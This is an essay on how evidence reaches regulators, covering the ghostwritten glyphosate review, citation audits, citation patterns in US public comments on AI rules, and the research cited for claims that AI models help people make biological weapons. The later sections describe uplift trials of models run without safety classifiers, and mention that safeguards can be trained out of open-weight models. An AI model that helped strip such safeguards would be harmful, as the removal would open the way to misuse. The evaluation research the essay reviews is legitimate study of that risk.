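The editorial's strongest point is that regulators and expert panels in Europe, the United States and Japan, along with a joint panel of two United Nations agencies, later examined glyphosate with access to the missing studies and reached similar conclusions. But Borgert and colleagues also count two journal articles as confirmation, and neither provides good confirmation. One, from 2016, reports the findings of four expert panels, and Gary Williams was again the first author. In 2018 three glyphosate papers that Williams had co-written received long corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its role in the work. The other is a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, a German toxicologist. One of its authors was a Monsanto employee, and Greim is one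 of the 66 people who signed the editorial.

This part of the defence is close to circular, because it supports a paper that Monsanto helped to write by citing other papers that Monsanto was also involved in. Rejecting those two articles is no reason to reject the regulators' assessments. Ten of the 66 signatories disclosed work connected with glyphosate, including Borgert, who had taken part in regulatory or legal proceedings for a party with a possible interest in it. These disclosures are a reason to check the signatories' claims about access and procedure, but they don't weaken the argument about the regulators.

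Van den Berg has refused to reverse his decision. He told Retraction Watch that he had made it independently, based on the guidelines that journals follow.

### Two more reviews under investigation

By June 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis was investigating the Greim review and a 2013 review by the toxicologists Larry Kier and David Kirkland, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kaurov considers these two more consequential for regulation than the 2000 paper, and points to a 2018 document from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that cites both. The legal scholar Jason MacLean, who joined him and Oreskes in asking for their retraction, argues that regulators used the Greim review to answer IARC's classification. (MacLean has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.)

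The evidence that Monsanto ghostwrote the Greim review and the Kier and Kirkland review is weaker than the evidence against the 2000 review. The 2015 email named Greim, Kier and Kirkland as people who might sign a future paper, which does not show that Monsanto wrote their earlier reviews. For the Greim review, however, GMWatch quotes a Monsanto executive's performance evaluation for 2015, which lists among his achievements that he "ghost wrote cancer review paper Greim et al." Bayer calls the allegations absurd and notes that the article openly named a Monsanto employee as a co-author. Kirkland denies any ghostwriting and says that he and Kier deliberately ignored suggestions from glyphosate's manufacturers.

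Unlike the 2000 review, the Greim review drew on tumour counts from 14 long-term rodent studies, including the competitors' studies that Williams and his co-authors had not seen. It found no evidence that glyphosate caused cancer. If Taylor & Francis retracts the review, that conclusion will lose its standing, but regulators will still be able to read the rodent studies.

### What regulators would conclude without the review

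Excluding the 2000 review removes no experiments from the evidence. For an agency that has examined the underlying studies itself, the review is a second opinion on the same data, so excluding it should change very little. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) took this view in 2017, when, according to Borgert and colleagues, it found that ghostwriting would not have altered its assessment.

Experts who spoke to the Science Media Centre, a New Zealand organisation that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, disagreed about how far this holds in practice. Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist, welcomed the retraction but thought it would have minimal effect on current decisions, because regulators work from hundreds of experimental studies. Shaw pointed to a 2016 assessment for New Zealand's environmental regulator, which cited the review and also found that glyphosate was not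 a carcinogen, and inferred that the review had influenced it. The citation alone doesn't establish that. Shaw's stronger evidence is that both documents addressed only whether glyphosate damages DNA and left out other ways a chemical might cause cancer, such as by acting like a hormone. A review can pass on such an omission even to someone who reads the original studies, although the omission may simply reflect common practice in the field.

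Regulators also do less of their own reading than the defence of the retracted paper implies. During the European assessment that ended in 2017, EFSA asked Germany's risk-assessment institute for an updated review of the literature. *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment*, which strongly criticises the European agencies, reports that the institute found the number of industry papers overwhelming and supplied an amended version of a review by the manufacturers' Glyphosate Task Force. EFSA also let industry representatives see its evaluation before publication but refused environmental groups the same access. EFSA said the representatives normally corrected only factual errors and typing mistakes.

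A ghostwritten review has more influence on a regulator that is short of staff or time. The US drug regulator has enough staff to analyse the raw data and can ignore such a review, but an agency without that capacity will rely on somebody else's summary. This is why Kaurov and Oreskes worry about the EPA, where the Trump administration began dismantling the research office in 2025 and planned to lay off about three-quarters of its research staff. They expect the agency to depend more on published literature as a result.

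The main dispute about glyphosate is over how to interpret the animal and human studies, and the retraction does not settle it. *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment* objects that seven of twelve animal studies found more tumours and that European authorities dismissed all seven, though their rules require only two independent positive studies. In November 2026 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released two systematic reviews, one of human studies and one of animal experiments, and a third paper combining them. The Polish site Geekweek, in *Niepokojące ustalenia w sprawie glifosatu*, reports that the researchers found evidence of several cancers in rodents and an association in people between exposure and blood cancers, including non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, but cautioned that the human studies were not fully consistent. They re-examined many years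 of existing research, without running new experiments, and came to a different view from the EPA's.

The agreement between regulators is also weaker evidence than the number of agencies suggests, because they all assessed the same company-run rodent studies. Each agency could have found a mistake that the others had missed, but a flaw in those studies would affect all of their assessments.

In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the human-health part of the EPA's earlier decision on glyphosate and ordered the agency to reconsider its finding that the chemical was "not likely" to cause cancer. The legal deadline for the new review was 1 October 2026, and the EPA has still not issued a decision. The agency was still collecting literature in September, and Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, reported that it expected to finish its updated risk assessment early in 2027.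 The delay is not unique to glyphosate, since about 800 pesticide reviews had the same deadline and the EPA had completed few of them, according to National Law Review's *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (2026). The agency's conclusions were unlikely to change significantly unless strong new evidence emerged, according to National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026), published in August before the NIH papers appeared.

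### The European duty to notify studies

Monsanto's part in the review came to light only because people sued. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, told AFP that there are probably many such papers and that they are very hard to find without litigation, TerraDaily reports. Such lawsuits have become harder to bring in the United States. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that people cannot sue Bayer under state law for leaving a cancer warning off Roundup's label, according to Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* If the ruling leads to fewer lawsuits, less internal company material would become public.

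In 2017 more than a million people signed a petition asking the European Union to ban glyphosate and to base pesticide approvals only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The EU kept industry's studies in the process but passed Regulation 2019/1381 to make companies disclose more from the start. The regulation has applied since March 2021 and covers pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and other products that EFSA assesses.

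When a company commissions a study to support an application, it must notify EFSA of the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned start and end dates. The laboratory must also notify EFSA of the study, so EFSA can compare the two records. As with trial registration in medicine, the aim is to stop companies from quietly dropping studies with unfavorable results.

The penalty for breaking the rule is delay. If a company, without good reason, fails to notify a study that it includes in its application, the application is invalid. The company can notify the study and reapply, but the authorities wait six months before they start to process the new application. A company that notifies a study and then leaves it out of its application faces a similar delay. For a product with large annual sales, a six-month delay can cost more than many fines, although a company might still accept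 it to hide a very damaging result.

EFSA must also publish the studies in an application, except for confidential details, and invite comments on them. In cases of serious controversy, the European Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own study to check the company's evidence.

These rules came too late for the EU's latest decision on glyphosate, a ten-year renewal granted in 2023, because the manufacturers had already applied in 2019. The duty to notify would not have caught the review by Williams, Kroes and Munro either, because it applies to studies that support an application, not to articles that a company helps to place in a journal. Publishing the data would have helped more, because in 2000 toxicologists with no connection to Monsanto could have compared the review with the studies behind it, without having to trust its authors.

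## Public comments on US AI rules: counting who cites whom

Finding out what evidence a document rests on is usually easier than finding out who helped to write it, because citations are public. It took a lawsuit, for example, to show that Monsanto had helped to write a safety review. A citation audit traces the evidence a document cites, and researchers have begun to apply parts of this method to the comments that companies, universities and campaign groups send to US agencies about AI. In these comments, companies cite less than other organisations do, and a few dozen organisations of several kinds account for most of the self-citation.

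### How a citation audit works

An auditor starts from one precise claim, because the same paper can be good evidence for one claim and irrelevant to another. There are then five steps:

1. List every work that a document cites in support of the claim.
2. Follow each work's own citations until they end at a root source.
3. Record who wrote the root source and who paid for it.
4. Check whether the root source supports the claim.
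5. Count the independent roots.

Software can do much of the listing, but somebody who knows the subject has to read the sources. (Kaurov and Oreskes worked in the other direction with the glyphosate review, from one paper forward to everything that cited it.)

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) audited a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. He found 242 papers that discussed this belief, linked by 675 citations about it. A colleague checked his reading of 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

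Ten of the papers with original data mattered most. Four supported the belief, but all four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Greenberg called this pattern citation bias and named two other distortions.

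Amplification means that support for a claim grows through papers that contain no data on it. Papers cited reviews, which cited other reviews, so by 2007 the 675 citations formed more than 220,000 chains supporting the claim. Four review papers by one research group appeared in 95% of those chains.

Invention means creating a fact through citation alone. For example, some early papers suggested that the protein might build up before other damage appears. Later papers cited them as having shown this, and about a quarter of the citations on this point were to papers that did not mention it. In a related distortion, three papers cited a study as confirming the belief, although it found none of the protein in three of its five patients.

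The distortions also affected public spending. Greenberg obtained nine successful applications for US government research grants on the subject, and eight contained citation bias or invention. His audit shows that a belief with hundreds of citations rested mainly on one laboratory's work, and that most authors had ignored the evidence against it. He did no experiments, so the audit cannot establish whether the protein damages muscle.

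### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A policy brief cites ten works for the claim that a certain safeguard prevents most misuse of an AI model. An auditor finds that six of them trace back to one experiment, two to a test that a company ran but never published, and the last two to separate studies. The four roots therefore have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. One way to summarise this is the effective number of sources:

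1 ÷ (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 2.4

Ecologists use the same formula, the inverse Simpson index, to measure species diversity. The 0.42 is the chance that two citations picked at random lead to the same root, if the same citation can be picked twice. Ten works can score from 1, if they all share a root, to 10, if each has a different root. The brief's ten citations are only about as varied as if they were spread evenly over two or three roots.

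The number doesn't account for who funded each study. If the company behind the unpublished test also paid for the main experiment, the shares by funder are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number of funders is only 1.5. The formula also leaves out study quality, so a survey of 20 users counts as much as a trial with 2,000. It also leaves out studies that the brief failed to cite, which were the main problem in Greenberg's case.

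The index can also change when the evidence does not. If the brief cited only one of the six works that repeat the main experiment, the score would rise from 2.4 to 3.6, although the claim would have the same support. The index is therefore useful as a warning that a long list of citations may be repetitive. To judge the claim, a regulator should look at the four roots separately and ask the company for its unpublished test.

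Tracing citations by hand is slow. *Micropublications*, a follow-up to Greenberg's work, proposes a common data format that links each claim to its supporting data and methods, which would let researchers share the work of building citation networks. Policy documents have no such format yet, and people traced the citations by hand for the audit of claims about AI and biological weapons in the next section.

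### What commenters on AI rules cite

Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments from the public and consider them. Agencies also invite comments when they are only gathering information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington, counts the evidence supplied in such comments on AI.

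The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at 10 agencies. Dockets are the public files in which agencies keep their proposals and the responses to them. The researchers then removed comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments. Individuals had written most of the short comments, so the results describe organisations much better than they describe the general public.

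Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, extracted every sentence with a link, footnote or reference, along with the source cited. To check its work, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences they had marked, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. It also had to name the commenter's organisation when the government's records didn't, and it missed about a third of those in the test set.

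Next, the researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites. They used simple rules where they could, and a second model, Claude Opus 5, looked up the unclear cases. When 623 of its confident answers were checked by hand, 620 were correct. More than half of the roughly 26,500 citations were to websites and about a fifth were to research articles.

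Tran and colleagues counted a citation as a self-citation if the commenter's own organisation had produced the source. A web page counted if it was on one of the organisation's sites, and a research paper counted if at least one author was from the organisation. This rule is broad for large institutions. If a law professor commenting on behalf of a university cites a paper by an engineer there, that counts as a self-citation even if the two have never met.

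Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers adjusted for length. At equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other type of organisation, but more than individuals. The table's second column shows this comparison. The other columns cover only research papers and are unadjusted.

| Commenter | Citations at equal length (business = 1) | Research works cited | Of these, the commenter's own | Preprints among its own |
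|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 748 | 117 (15.6%) | 64.1% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 443 | 7 (1.6%) | 28.6% |
| Government | 2.2 | 173 | 27 (15.6%) | 18.5% |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 1,302 | 179 (13.7%) | 48.6% |
| University | 2.4 | 1,146 | 462 (40.3%) | 38.5% |

These figures are evidence against one version of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues also suggest that the companies' low citation rate conflicts with their calls for evidence-based policy. That is less certain, because a citation is only one way to supply evidence. A company that describes its own test results or its experience with customers, without a link or footnote, would score zero, and this may be the information an agency most lacks.

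Trade associations, which typically represent industry, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents about twice as often. The researchers suggest that firms may write informally and leave the legal case to their associations. If so, an agency that wants to know what evidence an industry has supplied should count comments from both.

Of the 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation at least once, but 38 made 54.8% of all the self-citations, about 55 each. The other 741 averaged just over two. Some of the 38 may have cited themselves more because they sent more or longer comments, but large differences between organisations remained after the researchers adjusted for length and total number of citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

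The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own evidence more than other commenters did, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found this among food companies. About half of the business submissions on AI contained a self-citation, a share not reliably different from that of other types of commenter. The comparison is imperfect because data on authors' affiliations are more complete for research papers than for web pages, which makes self-citation by universities and government easier to detect.

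The paper's discussion includes a misleading statement that business commenters refer most often to their own research. The paper's table shows that universities do so far more often, in 40.3% of the research works they cited compared with 15.6% for businesses. The statement may have been meant to describe a narrower result, that businesses had the highest share of preprints among their own research.

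Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, made up 41.9% of all citations to research, counting each paper by its status on the day of the comment. After adjustment, no type of commenter differed significantly from the others. About 44% of the preprints have since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of the citations (75 of 117) were to preprints. This figure is a raw count, so a few companies that publish mainly through preprints could account for it, and the researchers offer it only as a lead for further study. An agency could reasonably ask for the data behind those preprints, since reviewers and competitors may not have checked them.

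The paper's title comes from a distinction in political science between an "honest broker", who widens a decision-maker's options, and an "issue advocate", who narrows them. Tran and colleagues describe businesses as issue advocates, and civil society groups as honest brokers because they cited many kinds of source. But a campaign group can cite laws, studies and news reports that all favour the same policy. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not show which policies the comments supported, so these labels are guesses about motive.

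### Why self-citation is weak evidence of bias

People often cite their own work because it is the most relevant. A laboratory that has spent years testing whether models can find software flaws will cite those tests when an agency asks about software flaws, and there may be few others to cite. A fair test would therefore compare an organisation's rate of self-citation with its share of the relevant research. If a company wrote 30% of the papers on a subject, and 30% of its citations on that subject are to its own papers, it cites itself no more than it would if it chose papers at random. A 30% rate would be suspicious if the company had written only 3% of the papers.

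The content of the cited work also matters. A company's finding that its own safeguard failed is a statement against interest, but it counts the same as a favourable result in a tally of self-citations.

Bias can also take the form of too little self-citation, which an auditor looking only for excessive self-citation would miss. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers on muscle disease had also published two of the six papers that weakened the belief. One of these two reported that other cells also produced the protein. Greenberg found that the laboratory's scientists never again cited it, although they made 104 citations to other papers with original data on the protein.

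The coding rule in the AI study also misses some ties. If a company pays for a university study and then cites it, the citation appears independent. Nor does the rule count a trade association as citing itself when it cites its members' research, which may help explain why trade associations' self-citation rate is only 1.6%. Catching such cases requires the third step of an audit, recording who paid, which Tran and colleagues did not attempt. They also did not trace citations back to their original sources or check whether the cited sources supported the claims. Their study is a good record of who cites what, but it cannot show how much of the evidence on AI is circular.

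### What AI companies choose to study

Commenters can cite only research that exists, so researchers' choice of topics limits the evidence before any agency asks for it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The team used a language model to help classify the papers and identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

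The companies' safety research focused on alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended, and on testing, mostly before release. University researchers studied ethics and bias much more than the companies did. Neither group did much research on what happens once people use the products. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with risks such as misinformation and persuasion or with sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

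Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives, since a study of harm to customers could help someone sue. This is plausible, but the difference between 4% and 6% is too small to support it by itself. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did (16% against 12%). They published 24 papers on factual and coding errors, compared with the universities' 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall.

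The percentages are probably too low. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for keywords, such as "hospital" and "clinician" for medicine, so they could have missed a paper that mentioned only "patients". Three foundations funded the study through a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies, and the study's main recommendation is that companies share data on how people use their models. But anyone can recount the papers.

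A better explanation for the universities' gap is that companies hold the records of how customers use their models. As a result, an agency will find plenty of company research on whether a model has a dangerous capability, but little from anyone on how often deployed safeguards fail. A citation audit cannot reveal this kind of gap, because missing research leaves no citations to trace.

The companies' papers also averaged more citations: 78 each, after an adjustment for shared authorship, compared with 22 for university papers. People looking for the leading work on a topic are therefore more likely to find them, whatever the quality of the individual study.

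### Does industry-funded research mostly cite itself?

If company-funded researchers cited mainly one another, a long reference list could hide a narrow base of evidence. Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors tested this in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), using about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, mainly from 2018 to 2022. They divided the papers into three groups by acknowledged funding: industry, public or non-profit, and none.

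The paper measured what share of each group's citations went to industry-funded papers. The industry-funded group's share was 2 percentage points above the average of the three groups, which the paper calls moderate insularity. The other two groups favoured papers from their own group even more strongly. The abstract nevertheless describes industry-funded work as more insular than unfunded work, which would mislead anyone who read only the abstract.

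Company employees have little reason to thank their employer for funding, so the method probably put some papers written inside companies in the unfunded group. This would shrink the measured difference between the groups, so real insularity among company researchers could be higher than 2 points.

Studies of co-authorship show a similar pattern. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) analysed AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found far fewer papers with both academic and industry authors than random mixing would produce. Some shortfall is expected, since most people work with colleagues in the same building. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found a comparable division unrelated to funding. In 6,442 papers by two communities, one concerned with keeping advanced AI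 under control and the other with present harms such as discrimination, 83% of collaborations were within one community.

Insularity is therefore normal among research groups and a poor reason to single out industry. But it means that ten papers from ten institutions may share the same assumptions, and neither the effective number of sources nor a list of funders would show this.

A more practical concern for auditors is how much companies publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, reports that industry's share of papers has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The papers companies still publish are better documented than before, and now often give more of the details needed to repeat the work than academic papers do. Gnewuch and Ruas also found a decline after 2020 and suspect that companies are moving to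 preprints and their own websites. Auditors can therefore check companies' conference papers more easily than before, but the result behind an important claim may never have appeared in one.

### Other ways to reach a regulator

Nobody knows how much the comments on AI affect the rules. Many of the dockets in the AI study have not led to a regulation, so there is no outcome to compare with the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarises mixed findings from research on rulemaking in other fields. Some studies found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence than others on final rules. A study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cite comments to show a court that they considered them.

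Companies can also lobby officials in private, testify in Congress and speak through the media. Tran and colleagues think industry has a much greater advantage in these channels than in written comments. A company with good access to officials may not need to include much evidence in its public comments. The low number of citations in business comments is therefore compatible with either weak or strong industry influence on AI policy.

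Research can also reach government through think tanks. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations among about 2 million policy documents on all subjects from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited outside documents that drew on scientific research, those documents came from think tanks more often than from any other kind of organisation in the data. Think tanks with a political leaning cited those on their own side about five times as often as those on the other, and congressional committees tended to cite the think tanks closest to the majority party. This divide was smaller for documents that cited scientific research.

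Kim and colleagues did not examine who paid for the reports. A company or foundation that funds a think tank can get its evidence to an agency without submitting a comment. If the think tank cites its own report in a comment, a count like the one for AI would record a self-citation by a civil society group and omit the sponsor.

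## AI and biological weapons: tracing the citations behind calls to restrict open models

A developer that releases an open-weight AI model cannot take it back, and people who have downloaded the parameters can train the safeguards out of it. In September 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, published the policy paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which concluded that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, partly because they might help people make biological weapons.

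That November a writer using the pseudonym 1a3orn followed the paper's citations on biological risk, but not those for its other arguments, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong as *Propaganda or Science* (2023). 1a3orn looked for evidence on whether a model gives people anything they could not easily get from a search engine or a textbook. 1a3orn also looked for evidence on whether people are stopped from making biological weapons by a lack of information, rather than a lack of equipment, materials or practical skill.

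### Where the citations led

Some of the citations were only background, including two papers on AI systems that plan chemistry experiments. In one of these papers, human experts had built 17 specialised tools for the model, so the results could not show how much the model contributed. Another background citation was a statement from a biosecurity meeting convened by the think tank Helena. The statement mostly cited government documents.

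Other citations led to AI companies. The GovAI paper cited OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4 as evidence that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds, but the report was about compounds already publicly available online. The strongest evidence came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information from its models. In a blog post, the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but might become serious within two or three years.

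The GovAI paper also cited a newspaper article about testimony to Congress by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who made much the same argument. The blog post and the testimony appear to rest on the same set of tests, whose data Anthropic did not publish, so they should count as one piece of evidence. 1a3orn accepted that they were some evidence, but outsiders could not tell how the experts had compared the models with the internet, or whether they had tested the internet at all.

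Anthropic's warning about its own technology deserves little of the extra weight given to statements against the speaker's own interest. Anthropic does not release its models' parameters, so a restriction on open models would mainly burden its competitors.

The remaining two citations were to research. One was an overview without experiments, which left open whether chatbots teach people about dangerous biology better than search engines do. The other described a classroom exercise in which three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens and discussed how a person might obtain them. But no students tried the task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots had made it easier. 1a3orn ran a handful of searches and judged that most of the alarming information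 was easy to find online.

The exercise still became a standard reference. The GovAI paper cited it twice, and the overview, the Helena statement and a report by the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, also cited it. These citations fit what Greenberg called amplification, because the papers added no data. Only two root sources in the biological weapons chain might have shown how much AI helped. Anthropic had not published one, and the other lacked the necessary comparison.

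While 1a3orn was writing, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a second experiment. Participants with some knowledge of biology questioned two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2, one of which the researchers had stripped of its safeguards and trained further on virology papers. This study also had no group that used only a search engine. After critics objected that the extra training could explain the results, the researchers posted a revised version of the paper stating that the training had made almost no difference. According to 1a3orn, they reported no experiment to support this claim.

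### A foundation as the interested party

1a3orn also traced the funding, much of which came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the classroom study's authors worked, and half a million dollars to Helena. The overview's author had received $77,000, GovAI at least $5 million and the Center for AI Safety at least $4 million. So the same foundation had supported people who ran the classroom study, people who cited it and the institute that used it in a policy paper.

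Open Philanthropy funded this evidence, but it was not a regulated party. It had no product, so a rule on open models would not have affected its sales or costs. Its stake was its policy aim of reducing the risk of catastrophes, so any bias would probably favour finding danger, whereas a drug company's bias favours finding safety. The large studies of the funding effect in medicine measured commercial sponsors, so their figures do not apply to a foundation.

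1a3orn offered two explanations for the pattern. The foundation might have funded honest research that happened to lack control groups, which policy writers then misrepresented. Or it might have wanted, and got, studies just good enough to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn thought the truth could lie between the two.

Critics of the second explanation had some evidence. One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also paid for a paper, not mentioned in the essay, which argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that controls on access would do little to reduce that risk. Someone who had spent 18 months at another organisation funded by the foundation could recall only one project that the foundation had asked for. Both points count against the idea that the foundation paid for particular conclusions, but they are compatible with a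 subtler bias, in which a funder mostly supports people who already share its concerns, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues described for companies.

Other replies were about what the GovAI paper had claimed. One commenter quoted a footnote: "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". The paper also made no prediction about the next generation, and asked developers to assess the risks and hold back a model if the risks outweighed the benefits. A request for an assessment needs much less evidence to justify it than a ban does. 1a3orn admitted giving too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but objected that the paper described dangers from models that might be far off and then recommended steps to take soon. One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the criticism of the cited biology research was valid.

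The team behind SecureBio's second experiment considered including a search-engine group but decided against it. One author agreed that, without such a group, the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism. This concession went against the author's own interest, and it settles the main point about the study's design.

The same author argued that future models would increase the risk because a chatbot can act as a cheap expert tutor. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet on AI having almost no effect on drug research in the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons research should be different. This is a good reason to expect that models will eventually help with weapons research, since the same biology serves both purposes. But it does not establish when, and a model that speeds up a well-equipped laboratory might still do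 little for a novice without one.

The hardest disagreement was about secrecy. A SecureBio employee said that researchers in this field sometimes rely on evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for laws based on secret information should be above reproach, and should pay informed critics to examine its case. A regulator could do some of this checking itself by reviewing dangerous findings in confidence, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with trial data.

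### The first large laboratory trial

Studies with comparison groups soon followed. In January 2024 the research institute RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment in which some participants planned a biological attack using AI and the internet, and others used only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for AI. Both were written exercises, and someone with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

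Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory work directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The tasks used harmless materials but required skills similar to those needed to make a virus. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know which group a participant was in.

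Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. AI seemed more useful for parts of the work. People who had it were more likely to succeed at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference was not quite significant, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

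The trial was too small to rule out an important benefit, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would have found no significant benefit at least 95% of the time if AI had no effect, and 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds. Finding no significant benefit therefore favours "no effect" over "doubled" by a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 ÷ 0.64, or 1.5, which is as weak as the interested source's favourable report in the earlier illustration. The ratio for "no effect" over "tripled" is about 3.5.

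The funding was more mixed than in 2023. It came from the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies set up and finance, and from two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. They thanked staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations, and declared no competing interests.

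The advisory board also assessed whether publication would be dangerous and authorised it. Two funders therefore had a say, though not a majority, in whether the results were published, so the trial does not fully meet the condition that no interested party controls publication. Public registration limits the possible harm, because outsiders would have known about the trial and could have asked for the results. The team also published its analysis code. The finding suited the companies because it made their models look less dangerous, but a funder that works on biological risk probably did not welcome it.

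### How far experts had overestimated the models

In 2023 much of the case against open models rested on expert judgement, including Anthropic's interpretation of its own tests. The trial provided a check on that kind of judgement. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts, with a median of 40%.

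The forecasters also overestimated how well the group without AI would do, predicting 12%, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the tasks were for novices. But most also expected AI to make a large difference. This is a reason to give less weight to expert predictions about AI and biology when no experiment supports them, whoever pays the experts.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters evidently thought that novices' laboratory skills were only one part of the risk.

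The trial may also be weak evidence about newer models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them had gone on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the manual part could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

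This matters because many people had read the result as proof that the main obstacle was practical skill, which a chatbot cannot easily teach. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the models, and they found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. That is evidence that a new trial could find a larger effect, though novices might still fail to carry out better advice. SecureBio has worked on biological risks from AI for years, so it may also be more inclined than others to look for reasons why the trial found so little.

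### Large gains on a computer

AI helps novices much more when the work takes place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to more than 17% with AI. On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

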